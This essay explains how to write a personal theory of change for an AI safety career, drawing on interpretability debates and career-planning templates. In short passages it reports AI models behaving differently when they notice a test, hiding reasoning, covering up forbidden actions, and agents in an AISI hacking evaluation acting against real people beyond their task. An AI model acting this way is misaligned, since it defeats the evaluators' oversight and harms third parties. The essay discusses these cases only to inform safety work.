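# Writing a personal theory of change for an AI safety career

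## What a personal theory of change is and where the practice came from

A software engineer who wants to lower the risks from advanced AI might write: "I will build tests that show whether an AI model behaves differently when it suspects someone is watching, and give them to the government institutes that examine new models. If the institutes use the tests, a developer with a deceptive model will learn that before release and have a strong reason to hold the model back."

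Those two sentences are a personal theory of change, which is a stated sequence of causes and effects that runs from one person's work to a reduction in AI risk, with the assumptions at each step. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes through misuse or loss of human control, write these theories to decide what to work on next. The engineer's version rests on assumptions that are open to dispute, such as that the tests will still work on next year's models, and that a developer who gets bad news will delay the product rather than just train the model to pass.

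A theory of change differs from a career goal, a plan and a statement of motivation. A career goal such as "get a job at an AI safety institute" names a position but leaves out what would happen in the world once the engineer held it. A plan lists actions and dates, but someone could complete them all without affecting AI risk. A statement of motivation explains why the engineer cares, but even a sincere one may give no reason to think the work will help. If the institute turns the engineer down, the career goal has failed, but the theory of change may still hold, since a university group could build the same tests.

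### How charities use it

Theories of change came to AI safety from charities and their funders. NPC's *Theory of change in ten steps*, a handbook from a British organisation that advises charities, uses the example of One Small Step, an imaginary charity for young people at risk of leaving school without a job or a place in education or training. Activities are what the charity's staff do, such as supporting young people directly. Outputs are the things those activities produce that a manager can count, such as sessions. Outcomes are the resulting changes in the young people, such as better skills, and impact is the lasting change the charity exists to bring about, in this case steady work. Assumptions are the conditions that must hold for each step to lead to the next. One is that local employers have entry-level jobs to offer, because without them even excellent support will leave the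 young people unemployed.

In NPC's experience, charities often know what they do but are less sure what it achieves, so much of the value of a theory of change comes from filling in the steps between. NPC advises charities to study the problem and its causes first, then work backwards from the impact they want to the outcomes that would make it likely, and from those outcomes to their activities. It advises staff to finish by looking for weak assumptions as their own worst enemy would.

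NPC also tells charities to include an important step whether or not anyone can measure it. That advice suits fields where results are distant, and AI safety is an extreme case. The hoped-for result is that a catastrophe does not happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a given person had done something else. People can check the middle of the chain within a working life, such as whether an institute adopted a test. Including steps that nobody can measure also carries a risk. NPC treats the theory and data collection as belonging together, and where data are scarce, a chain of plausible steps can go unchallenged for years.

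### Research agendas and the interpretability dispute

AI safety researchers often call a theory of change a theory of impact, and they have mostly applied the idea to research agendas. By 2023 it was an ordinary interview question. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 experts which research direction would most reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and tests of models' outward behaviour. A few respondents objected to the whole project because they thought people in the field already spent too much time on theories of impact.

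Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and the long argument over it is the best example of what happens when researchers write down their theories of impact. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good, rather than writing its rules by hand. Nobody can tell why the model answers as it does just by reading those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out piece by piece, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software without its source code. It is not obvious how this would prevent a catastrophe.

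Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 theories of how interpretability research could have an impact, which he had heard while working on the subject at Anthropic. Some are technical, such as that researchers could see why a model misbehaves and fix it faster, or audit a finished model for deception before release. Others are political, such as that regulators could demand audits, or that clear evidence of a deceptive model could persuade rival companies to slow down together. One is only a rhetorical question about how understanding these systems could fail to help. A small discussion group gave its highest rating to faster alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and its second highest to auditing for deception, though Nanda warned that the ratings were off the cuff.

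Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind showed the value of the exercise when he commented on Nanda's list and examined each step of the auditing story. He argued that if a finished model passes a company's audit, it would have been fine without the audit. If it fails, the company holds it back, and a less careful company releases a dangerous one instead. For the audit to matter, people must have been unsure about the danger, the tools must produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the time gained must be enough to make a difference. Shah preferred to use interpretability tools during training, where the argument has fewer steps because the tools directly prevent training from producing a deceptive model.

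Nanda had the opposite view. He thought that rewarding a model during training for looking clean to the tool may teach it to fool the tool, whereas a model that had never received feedback on its internal thoughts would not have learned to hide them. A year later, Shah added that he had undersold auditing, because a company's rivals have less reason to race if they know it audits deeply. This did not settle the matter, but the two researchers had learned that they favoured interpretability for incompatible reasons.

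Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. He recalled that after he gave a talk on AI risks and interpretability, a listener asked what the point of the work was. He mainly argued that other methods usually do the same job better. Nanda had cited the discovery that models can suddenly gain an ability during training. Segerie answered that researchers found this by measuring behaviour and only afterwards explained it with interpretability. He also expected that if a company discovered deception in a model, it would do so through ordinary prompting.

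Segerie was most confident in criticising the idea of listing every feature in a model (roughly, every concept it represents internally) and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a system that only recognises guns. The worrying properties, such as skill at hacking, are abilities of the whole system, and no single part has to look dangerous. He added two drawbacks that a list of benefits leaves out. Better understanding of models could help companies build more powerful ones, and too many junior researchers were crowding into one subject.

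Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied under Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought people in alignment spend too much effort working backwards from the end they want and too little working forwards from research that gives useful feedback, though he granted that the field was probably overweighting interpretability. Shah replied that he saw the work mainly as a bet on creating new capacities that later safety techniques could build on.

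Segerie answered that Ngo's argument proved too much. He had a point, because the appeal to Galileo would justify almost any research that somebody finds interesting, and it doesn't help a newcomer choose between two such projects. But much of Segerie's case was that he couldn't see how something could work, which is weak evidence about techniques nobody has invented yet. He later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect, and that new methods for splitting a model's activity into readable parts had made him more hopeful. Looking back on his list, Nanda still thought it better to keep several theories of impact in mind than to reason from a single fragile one.

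### What interpretability teams aim for now

The leading teams have since changed their goals. In March 2025 Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* still described the aim broadly, saying that a view of a model's mechanisms would let people check whether the model shares human values and deserves trust. The company called the research one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments. In September Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

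In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues explained their team's new direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, which they now saw as one bet among several, and wanted to solve problems that stand directly between today's models and a safe outcome. In their method, a focused project starts with a theory of change. The team picks an intermediate goal towards that outcome, then finds a task on current models that will show whether the work is getting closer to the goal.

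Their main example came from Anthropic's usual alignment tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero because the model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with noticing tests from the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In the DeepMind team's terms, the theory of change is that people must be able to judge how well aligned future models are. The stepping stone is to stop models acting differently under test, and the task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

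The case counts against Segerie's expectation that ordinary prompting would be enough for detection, since tests of the model's behavior gave the wrong answer. It also supports part of his complaint, because the method that worked was simple and required very little understanding of the model. The DeepMind team admitted that it had spent much of 2024 improving one technique using a score whose meaning was unclear, and that it had learned more from trying the technique on concrete tasks. The team also allowed researchers to follow their curiosity, but only for about two weeks before they have to look for a task that would test the insight.

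Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but had turned over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The chain from the research to lower risk is now much shorter than most chains on Nanda's list, and outsiders can observe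 more of it.

### Governance research and its distance from decisions

A similar argument about AI governance, the study and practice of how laws, institutions and company rules should steer AI, came from the advocacy side in 2025. It began with a headcount showing that, in the United States, more than three people were researching AI governance full time for every one who was lobbying or campaigning for it. If the aim is to change the incentives of AI developers, a legislator who passes a binding law does that directly. An advocate who persuades the legislator is one step away, and the person who drafts the bill is two. Someone who comments on other people's proposals is at least three steps away, and a scholar who classifies types of risk is four or more, as is much published research.

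Supporting work is more valuable when there are more people for it to support. One surveyor is very useful on a building site with a thousand workers, but if the crew is two friends, neither should spend the year surveying. On this view, a fifth paper about types of risk does little good when only a few dozen advocates could use it, and many researchers should either become advocates or write things that advocates can use in meetings.

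One reply is that research, including abstract research, still matters because nobody yet has good enough answers about what governments should do. This reply is weaker if one expects dangerous systems soon, because the field would then have to act on the answers it has. The number of steps between research and its effect is also a poor measure on its own. The first study to show which of many curable diseases doctors are neglecting may be several steps from any patient and still help millions, because many people are ready to use it. It matters more whether someone is willing to use the work at the next step, and a researcher can often find that out with a few phone calls.

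### From agendas to people

Funders also ask about theories of change, both for projects and for the people applying. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), says its grantmakers are most excited about "projects and people with a clear theory of change", though they will still fund work with a vaguer case or a less direct path if they judge it good enough. They also consider an applicant's track record and what they might learn from making the grant. Some of the fund's team had earlier funded Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted such work, partly to learn whether the approach could succeed.

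Students learn a version of the idea that is already partly about their own careers. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* works through several versions of a case for a thesis on AI safety. In the weakest, the student says only that the topic is important. In a better one, the student names a company whose internal rules the thesis should influence. In the version Effective Thesis considers best, the student admits that the company may ignore the recommendations and adds that the work will also build skills and connections that lead to a job at a safety-focused lab, where the student could contribute more directly. This second route is a sensible addition, but nearly any thesis could offer it, so it does little to help a student choose between topics unless the student specifies which skills the thesis would build and what the later job would change.

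The same approach extends easily from a thesis to a career. BlueDot Impact, a London startup, has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022 in courses on AI safety and related subjects, which it describes as the main way into the field. By spring 2026 it had raised $35 million and had a staff of seven. Its free, self-paced project *Personal Theory of Impact* is for people who have finished an introductory course and understand the dangers in outline, but do not yet know what they should do themselves. 80,000 Hours gives free advice to people who want their careers to help with large global problems. Its planning material asks related questions, starting with which problems are most pressing.

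The habit is still uncommon outside these circles. People who work for charities or organise student movements routinely write theories of change for their organisations but seldom write one for themselves.

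## Writing the argument from your work to lower AI risk, and testing it

To write a personal theory of change, a person answers five questions in order: what could go wrong, what would prevent it or limit the damage, who would have to act differently, how the work would reach those people, and which of these answers is most likely to be wrong. For example, a security engineer who protects a bank's computers might consider moving to evaluation work, which means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

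### From a threat to a job

She starts with a threat model, a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In hers, a company releases an AI agent that can break into computer networks unaided, and a criminal group uses it to shut down power grids in several countries at once. Writing the first draft from memory helps her find the beliefs she has borrowed from other people without checking, because those are where she gets stuck.

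A threat model can be clear but too general to use. For example, one short threat model is that people will lose control to any system that is smarter than they are, pursues goals, learns from experience and costs little to copy. If that is right, it is a strong reason not to build such a system, but an engineer can't use it to decide which tests to write.

For the second question, *Defusing AGI Danger* suggests writing a specific story of how AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) causes harm, and breaking one of the story's assumptions. The engineer's story assumes that the agent has the skill, that the company misses the danger or releases the agent anyway, that the criminals get hold of it, and that the grid operators have left flaws unrepaired. A tester can break the second assumption. Someone who screens an AI company's customers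 works on the third, and someone who repairs grid software works on the fourth. The engineer may already have the skills to repair grid software, which would give her an alternative to the move she had in mind.

*You Should Think About What Needs to Go Right* recommends working backward by describing a future one would like to live in, listing what that future needs, and saying which item the work makes more likely. Its reason is that preventing one disaster after another may still not lead to a good world. The engineer can use this as a second check. For example, a measure that keeps hacking tools from criminals by giving one company sole control of them might fail it.

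The third question is who must act differently. Beth Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, made an early case for evaluation work by reasoning backwards from a dangerous release. The people responsible probably either thought the model was safe and were wrong, or knew it was risky but felt that someone else would do something dangerous if they held back. A good test addresses the first problem directly, but it helps with the second only if companies have agreed beforehand which results will trigger which safeguards. For the engineer, the people who must act differently are the executives who approve releases, and it matters a great deal whether they have already made such a commitment.

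She then has to say how her results would reach those executives, and which assumption she trusts least. Her first full draft might read: "I will join an AI company's evaluation team and build harder hacking tests than it has. One of these tests will reveal an ability that other testers would have missed. Our report will go to the executives who approve releases, and they will limit access to the model until grid operators have repaired the flaws it can exploit. My weakest assumption is that the executives will limit access when a rival is about to release something similar."

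### How specific the story should be

Advice on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, is to make the story of how the work lowers AI risk unreasonably specific. The story is meant to test the plan, so it doesn't matter that each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If someone cannot imagine even one concrete way for a plan to produce the result they want, something is probably wrong with the plan. A concrete story also gives friends and colleagues something to criticise.

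The same advice includes an example about biological risk, in which a researcher considers joining the evaluation team at an imaginary AI company called OpenBrain. Evaluations provide information about a system without making it safer, so they can help only if the results stop someone from building or releasing a dangerous one. OpenBrain is more likely to listen to its own team than to outsiders, which is a reason to work there. Biological weapons are frightening enough that a bad result might lead the company to withhold a model or slow down. The test the researcher is building must also give the company important information about that danger.

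Once the researcher has written this out, most of it can stay the same for months. For each new test, they only need to recheck the last two steps, which are whether the company would act on a result in this area and whether this test would add anything. The example also shows why reasonable people could disagree about the job. They should want it if they think OpenBrain has a fair chance of slowing down because of its own team's results, but will see much less value in it otherwise.

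A chain can be sound without being the best one available. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe requires countries to agree not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Politicians have to support the agreement, and they listen to the public to some degree. People are more likely to support an idea they have heard several times, so talking to friends and relatives about extinction risk does some good. Every step is plausible, but the same person could write to a member of parliament or find a larger audience, and the chain doesn't include a comparison with those options.

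A rough model for the comparison puts the decision-maker at the centre of an archery target and assumes that people in each ring have 5 to 10 times less influence than those one ring further in. For a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents are at the centre, their closest advisers are one ring out, and a policy writer whom the advisers read is two rings out, so the writer would have between a 25th and a 100th of a president's influence. People further out can make up for this by influencing more people, as BlueDot plans to do by teaching thousands of people a year, including civil servants.

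But the model gives implausible results if you add up many people's influence. A thousand civil servants three rings out would together have between one and eight times the influence of a president. In practice they wouldn't all push for the same outcome, and none of them can sign the treaty. The model is useful for noticing that a job is further from a decision than it looks, or for finding a similar job one ring closer. It doesn't show whether a particular person could get that job.

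Some good work lacks a complete argument for how it will lower AI risk. Jay Bailey's *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* (2026) compares such work to adding bricks to a wall, which becomes a little more useful with each one, unlike a bridge, which is useless half-built. Bailey sees his own work on standards for AI evaluations as a brick in a wall. He argues that a mature AI safety field will need solid safety standards, as aviation and rocketry have, and does not think he has to show exactly how they save the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international treaty, thinks in terms of bridges. It asks for what it believes is necessary to prevent extinction and regards anything less as insufficient.

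One reader answered Bailey with a comparison to climate policy. Removing the person who designs one part of a device for measuring gases in ice cores would do less damage than removing the head of the UN climate secretariat. But without most of the people in jobs like the first, there might have been no Paris Agreement for the secretariat to organise. This is a fair defence of small contributions, though a bridge builder would object that the Paris Agreement has not solved climate change. Someone writing a theory of change should say whether they think their work is part of a bridge or a wall. If it is a bridge, they need to say how much effort would finish it and who will supply the rest. If it is a wall, they can leave out the last steps, but almost any work could pass as a brick, so they still have to explain why theirs is a step in the right direction.

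### Putting numbers on the engineer's chain

The engineer can now put a probability on each link. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Link | Probability, if the earlier links hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the role | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| She finds a danger others would miss | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| The company acts on it | 0.4 | 0.024 |
| The action reduces harm | 0.3 | 0.0072 |

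The chain has a probability of 0.0072, or about 1 in 140. If the company's chance of acting is really only 0.1, the chain's probability falls to 0.0018, or about 1 in 560.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier links have held. The engineer should therefore estimate how often a company would act on a serious danger that its own team has demonstrated, which is probably more often than AI companies act on warnings in general. The condition can also lower the figure, because a danger that every other tester missed may be subtle, and subtle evidence persuades fewer executives. In the second link, "others" has to include the person who would have taken the job if she had not, since otherwise she claims credit for discoveries that the company would have made anyway.

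The chain also leaves out every other way she could help. Suppose she does not get the role, which has a probability of 0.7. She might instead publish a tool that keeps AI agents inside their test environments, with a 0.1 chance that a company adopts it and a 0.05 chance that it then prevents harm. That route has a probability of 0.0035. Only one of the two routes can happen, so their probabilities add, for a total of 0.0107. (If both could succeed, adding them would count the overlap twice.) The second route also makes her plan depend less on whether the company acts on her warnings. If the chance of that is only 0.1, the total falls by half, to 0.0053, whereas the first route alone would fall by three quarters.

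These figures give only the chance that her work reduces some harm, not the amount of harm it reduces, so none of them measures her impact. They are very sensitive to error. If each of the four probabilities in the table could be half or double the true value, the true product could be anywhere from 0.00045 to 0.115, a 256-fold range. She could also make the product smaller by splitting one link into three and giving each part a cautious probability.

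The numbers are useful for deciding which uncertainty she should look into first. She may be fairly sure that her chance of getting the role is between 0.2 and 0.4, so learning the exact figure could change the result by a factor of two at most. If she has no idea whether the company's chance of acting is 0.05 or 0.6, learning that figure could change the result by a factor of twelve. She should ask people who have worked there what happened the last time a test had worrying results, before she spends months preparing for interviews.

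*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* points out that grantmakers, too, often don't base their decisions mainly on explicit estimates of expected value (the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability). It cites Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, a former philanthropic fund, and reported that staff made rough calculations for only a minority of its grants.

There are two more reasons to distrust one's own numbers. People are often too confident in plans they have just made. In an informal exercise, three junior alignment researchers each planned a solution to a level of a puzzle game, estimated how likely it was to work, and tried it. They did this three times each, usually giving their plan about a 70% chance, and all nine plans failed. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three people playing one hard game. But the players hardly lowered their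 estimates even though they found out within minutes that they were wrong, and the engineer may wait years to find out that a plan has failed.

The other reason is that she may want the job for its pay or prestige, and so overrate the links that make it look worthwhile. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes facing this risk when he considered joining a leading AI company's safety team. He thought the incentives would affect him less than they affect most people, then noticed that most people who take such jobs probably think the same. He promised himself and several people close to him that he would donate everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would have paid. This removes much of the financial temptation, but not the appeal of the company's status or loyalty to colleagues one likes.

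### Why people skip the first step

One researcher has the impression that many people who do AI safety research full time have never written down the threat their work addresses. He bases this on one-to-one conversations with about 75 fellows on five short research programmes, including GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. He would expect someone who understands the danger to be able to explain at least one threat model step by step, predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, and write down their own view and notice where they are confused or relying on others. He thinks a large fraction of fellows cannot do any of these, and says this is more or less true of him too.

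He blames the way the programmes work more than the fellows. A fellowship lasts 8 to 12 weeks, barely long enough to start a project. Fellows usually work with a mentor who already has a research agenda, and a good mentee carries out a well-defined piece of it rather than spending three weeks asking whether the whole approach is right. Fellows also need a paper to show employers, who cannot easily see whether an applicant has come to understand the problem better. And it is embarrassing to admit to colleagues on a competitive AI risk programme that you don't know why AI is a risk, so the most confused people are the least likely to say so.

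This matters more in AI safety than in an established science. A chemist can do useful work without a theory of why chemistry matters, because chemists have largely agreed on which questions are worth asking. A newcomer to AI safety can rely on recommendations from 80,000 Hours or a large funder for a while, but can't use them to judge whether a particular project is worth doing.

The researcher grants that understanding may come from doing research, through experiments, dead ends and work with good mentors, and that many people get their best ideas this way. He would rather have a programme that pushes fellows to produce something than one that turns out 30 deeply confused people and no papers. He proposes only that, by the end of a fellowship, each fellow should be able to explain one threat model to an intelligent outsider.

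All this is one person's impression, based on conversations that mixed career advice, feedback and casual talk. He didn't test anyone. He also met more governance fellows than technical ones and is less sure about the technical fellows. Still, the reasons he gives would apply to almost any short programme that ends with a job search.

Segerie, the critic of interpretability, had the same gap in his own work. When the listener at his talk asked what the research was for, he froze. For months he had been telling people they could work on interpretability, without asking himself what chain of events would lead to an AI catastrophe and whether the research would interrupt it. When he finally worked backwards from what preventing a disaster would require, he could not connect his work to the threat. In 2026, he blamed his approach to the subject more than the subject itself. By then he had left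 technical research for policy and governance, which he called his current best guess.

He has also changed his mind about the kind of work the engineer is considering. In 2024 he argued publicly that evaluations might do more harm than good, because no outside test had ever forced a company to do anything, and a test without consequences can make a risky product look safe. Then the EU's AI Act introduced legal limits, and his organisation now carries out evaluations for the Act. This is the third link in the engineer's argument, which he thought was close to zero until a law raised it, at least on paper. The same tests may be worth more when a regulator uses them than when a company does.

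### Could the work do harm, and how would failure show?

A chain that lists only benefits is incomplete, because the work can also cause harm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a recent example from the engineer's own line of work. AISI had given AI agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, far outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluations. Anyone planning to build more realistic tests therefore has to explain what will keep the agents inside them.

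Other harms are less visible. A weak test may reassure executives who would otherwise have waited, and a detailed report on what a model can almost do may help engineers give it that ability. The engineer should estimate the probability of these harms too. If her chance of preventing harm is 0.0072 and her chance of causing equal harm is 0.005, the expected harm cancels most of the expected benefit.

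Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI strategy for years, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. He said that the more considerations people learn about, the closer their odds of helping rather than harming get to 50/50. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause and works on it himself, and he accepts that someone with a narrower aim can reasonably expect better odds. People who badly want to avoid causing a disaster may find it hard to consider that they might cause one. It can help to first imagine that the work did cause harm and decide what to do next, and only then ask how likely that harm is.

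The engineer also needs to know what failure would look like, because a project in this field can fail while seeming to succeed. A test may address a minor danger, or measure a serious one badly, and still attract users, funding and citations. The company could run the engineer's tests on every new model and praise them in public without ever basing a decision on them.

She can guard against this by writing down, before she starts, what she expects to see at each link and by when. For the second link, she can check whether other testers found the same dangers without her. For the third, she can check after each release whether her team's report changed the release date, the safeguards or who could use the model. If her team reports serious problems before three releases in a row and nothing changes, 0.4 was too high.

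## Turning the argument into next steps with career plan templates

The engineer now has an argument for how evaluation work would lower AI risk, but it doesn't explain how she could move from her job at a bank to an AI company's evaluation team. The argument could be sound even if she has no realistic chance of being hired. She could also have a clear route to a job that would make no difference to AI risk.

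Career plan templates mostly help people plan the route. BlueDot's exercises also include some work on what needs doing about AI. 80,000 Hours' templates apply to any global problem and cover in more detail what to do if the first choice fails.

### BlueDot's exercises

BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, the written exercise that closes its AI governance course, takes one to two hours. Participants spend about 20 minutes on where they think AI is heading, and name the two or three uncertainties that would most change their view of what should happen. They spend 15 minutes listing three to five things that need doing, and ask whether anyone is already doing each one well and what is holding it back, such as a lack of money, skilled people or political will. They then spend 25 minutes listing what they can offer, including things that rarely appear on a CV, such as where they live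 and whether they could manage six months without a salary.

Participants then answer questions meant to stop them hedging, such as what they would work on if they could choose only one thing for the next six months, and how they would spend a $1 million grant that arrived tomorrow. They also imagine that things have gone well by 2030, and explain what happened and what part they played. A careful answer would be a theory of change, but participants could also give a vague one, such as "governments passed good laws and I helped". They finish with one action for the next 30 days and a six-month plan, then ask their discussion group, friends or Claude for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong.

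The *Personal Theory of Impact* project takes much longer, at least 20 hours over two weeks. Participants read existing work on their chosen problem, talk to people who work on it and quickly try the work themselves. They then write a one- to two-page brief on what they would do with six months of full-time work, and why. BlueDot also asks for a log of whom they spoke to, what they read, what they tried or built, and what they learned. Anyone judging the result should read the log first, because a good writer can produce a persuasive brief without talking to anyone or trying the work, and a log that shows how a conversation changed the plan is harder to fake.

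BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a free 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks, in groups of about eight. In the last unit of the spring 2026 version, participants had 35 minutes to choose a focus, an hour to study one area in more depth and 70 minutes to make a plan, followed by an optional one-page summary. The planning step in *Unit 5* uses a Personal Action Plan Template by Dewi Erwan, which anyone can open with a free account. *Unit 6* uses the same template for people on the technical course.

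A plan can become much clearer during a course and still have no supporters. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, a microbiologist in Nigeria describes starting with a vague interest in using genetic sequencing to prepare for pandemics. The course helped narrow this to a mobile laboratory that would take samples in rural areas where nobody monitors wastewater. But nobody in biosecurity had found the idea interesting, and the microbiologist was still looking for collaborators and a funder. The lack of interest may be weak evidence about the idea's quality, since the microbiologist also thinks the field favours people from certain places. Even so, the next step is to find one person who would use the samples, before working out how to collect them.

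### The 80,000 Hours template and Megan Cansfield's plan

80,000 Hours' *Career planning template* has eight parts, and a reader can make a rough first attempt in an afternoon. A shorter 80,000 Hours online form takes as little as 20 minutes. In the template, the reader writes down what makes a job fulfilling, their existing skills and contacts, the two to five global problems that seem most pressing, and the longer-term paths that look promising. They then list at least ten possible next steps and narrow the list. The last parts cover backup plans, the main uncertainties, a review date and three dated next actions.

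80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* divides a career into three stages: exploring what to do, building career capital (skills, connections, credentials and savings that improve later options), and using that capital on important problems. People choose the stage that fits them now, because it affects what they should want from a job. Someone exploring, for example, should value a job that quickly shows whether they like the work, even if it achieves little.

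They also need a vision, which here means one to five problems and one to three types of role. The vision is broader than a particular job because specific plans nearly always change. Most of the effort should go into the next step, which typically lasts one to three years. They can find that step by working backwards, asking people in the field how someone with their background could reach the role in five years. They can also look for a step that would quickly rule the role out. For example, a would-be biotech researcher can apply for PhDs and see what happens. They can also work forwards, looking for unusual openings and for things that are already going better than expected.

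The guide takes its A/B/Z plan from *The Startup of You*, a book by LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman. Plan A is the preferred route, and Plan B is a nearby alternative. Plan Z is a temporary fallback that pays the bills, such as returning to a previous job or living with family. If Plan Z would be unacceptable, the person should change Plan A, perhaps by saving money for a year first.

Megan Cansfield, the guide's main example, studied Chinese at the University of Michigan and then went to graduate school in Beijing. She decided to work on risks that involve both AI and conflict between great powers. Her vision was to become an expert in international relations and advise the people negotiating international agreements on AI. Working backwards, she looked at the usual ways into policy, such as think tank internships and fellowships. Working forwards, she realised that living in China might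 give her less conventional options. She saw an advertisement for a Chinese social media analyst at the US Embassy in Beijing and got the job.

Her Plan A was to work her way up in the US government, ideally through a Washington think tank or an international affairs publication. Plan B was consulting on China or Asia, or another job in national security or the public sector. Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations, a field that does well in recessions. In 2024 she advised the US cybersecurity agency on working with other countries to protect infrastructure, and in 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

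80,000 Hours chose this example to illustrate its own advice, so it can't show how often the method works, but it does show why someone would use both directions. Cansfield's vision helped her see why an embassy job was worth taking, but she probably wouldn't have found that job by listing the standard routes into policy. The example is less useful as a theory of change, because her plan doesn't require her to have worked out whether advisers would improve a treaty. They can do so only if negotiators listen to them and would otherwise have agreed to something worse.

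### Does the longer workbook ask for a causal chain?

80,000 Hours' *8-step career planning course* is a more thorough workbook that readers can finish in a couple of hours or spread over eight weeks. They record their main uncertainties about problems, career paths, next steps and backup plans, then combine these into one list and decide which to investigate first.

The workbook comes closest to a causal chain when it asks readers what each problem needs. A companion article, 80,000 Hours' *How to generate ideas for longer-term paths*, suggests choosing an intervention and a role that lets one person direct a lot of work or money towards it. In its AI example, someone becomes a forecasting expert and advises important institutions that work on AI, which then make better decisions.

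This is the start of a chain, but a critic would want to know which decisions would change and how that would make a catastrophe less likely. Readers don't have to answer those questions. They finish with a shortlist of paths, which the article describes as pairs of a role and a problem, such as working on nuclear policy and looking for chances to improve it. The pairs are deliberately broad so that people can keep the same direction when particular jobs disappear. A theory of change needs more detail, so it is better to write it separately and bring it to the workbook.

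One completed copy of the shorter template shows what can happen otherwise. In *Need some feedback on my career plan*, a reader listed AI risk among five pressing problems and wrote that it needed talented engineers. Their Plan A was to become a software engineer, donate to charity, and perhaps pursue AI safety later. The template didn't require them to say what the engineers would do. Someone replied that the plan contained four to six different directions and suggested planning the next 6 to 12 months carefully to explore them. That was sensible advice for someone who had chosen "exploration" as their career stage, but a theory of change for even one AI safety job would have given them something to test.

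*You can use theories of change for career planning too* (Still, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop that added the missing step. The 40 to 50 participants first criticised a theory of change for a plant-based food campaign at a university, looking for big jumps and unstated assumptions. Then each of them imagined a job someone could do to address the problem they had ranked highest, and wrote a theory of change for it. This part took under 30 minutes. After that, they considered their own fit and filled in a spreadsheet of career ideas and small tests that could change their plans. The order is useful because people can judge a job more honestly before they start picturing themselves in it. The feedback was better than Still had expected, though nobody checked whether the participants made better plans.

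### Working backwards until there is something to do tomorrow

*Theory of Change*, a short set of instructions for working backwards from a goal, is a simpler method that leaves out career stages and backup plans. People write down their ultimate goal and the last step before it comes about. They ask what they would need to have or do to make that step happen, then ask the same about each answer until they reach something they could do tomorrow. Finally, they consider cutting any step they could skip without blocking the next one.

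On one anonymised worksheet of this kind, the goal was to "Make the development of AGI go well for the world". The last step was to become either a respected technical expert with influence over AGI or an expert in AGI strategy who could advise governments and funders. Asked whether this could happen tomorrow, the person wrote "doubtful". They would first need to choose between the two paths, test their personal fit (how well they were likely to do in the work compared with others who might do it), earn excellent credentials and build a strong network. Each of these had further requirements, such as publishing papers and finding out how well-connected people had met their contacts.

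Nearly all the steps for tomorrow are reading or conversations. The person planned to start on a reading list, ask five people how they formed their views of the subject, and talk to two people who are good at gaining prestige. Under networking, they planned to talk to people with strong networks, but wrote "who???" after that step.

This is partly because of the rule, since a beginner can start little tomorrow without preparation except reading and sending emails. Conversations are also a reasonable way to start when someone is choosing between technical work and strategy. But a concrete project similar to the long-term work comes up repeatedly in the middle of the worksheet, and no part of one made it into the steps for tomorrow. The person could have picked a published AI experiment and tried to repeat one small piece of it. In *We do not live by course alone*, an adviser to people entering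 AI safety describes often being asked which course to take next, and often replying, "None; go do stuff instead."

The worksheet also works backwards from the wrong goal. Its last step is for the person to become an expert, so every earlier step is about becoming one. If the last step had been "a company delays a dangerous model", it would have led to questions about who makes that decision and what evidence they lack. This was only a first attempt, and those questions are difficult, but asking them would have given the five conversations a clearer purpose.

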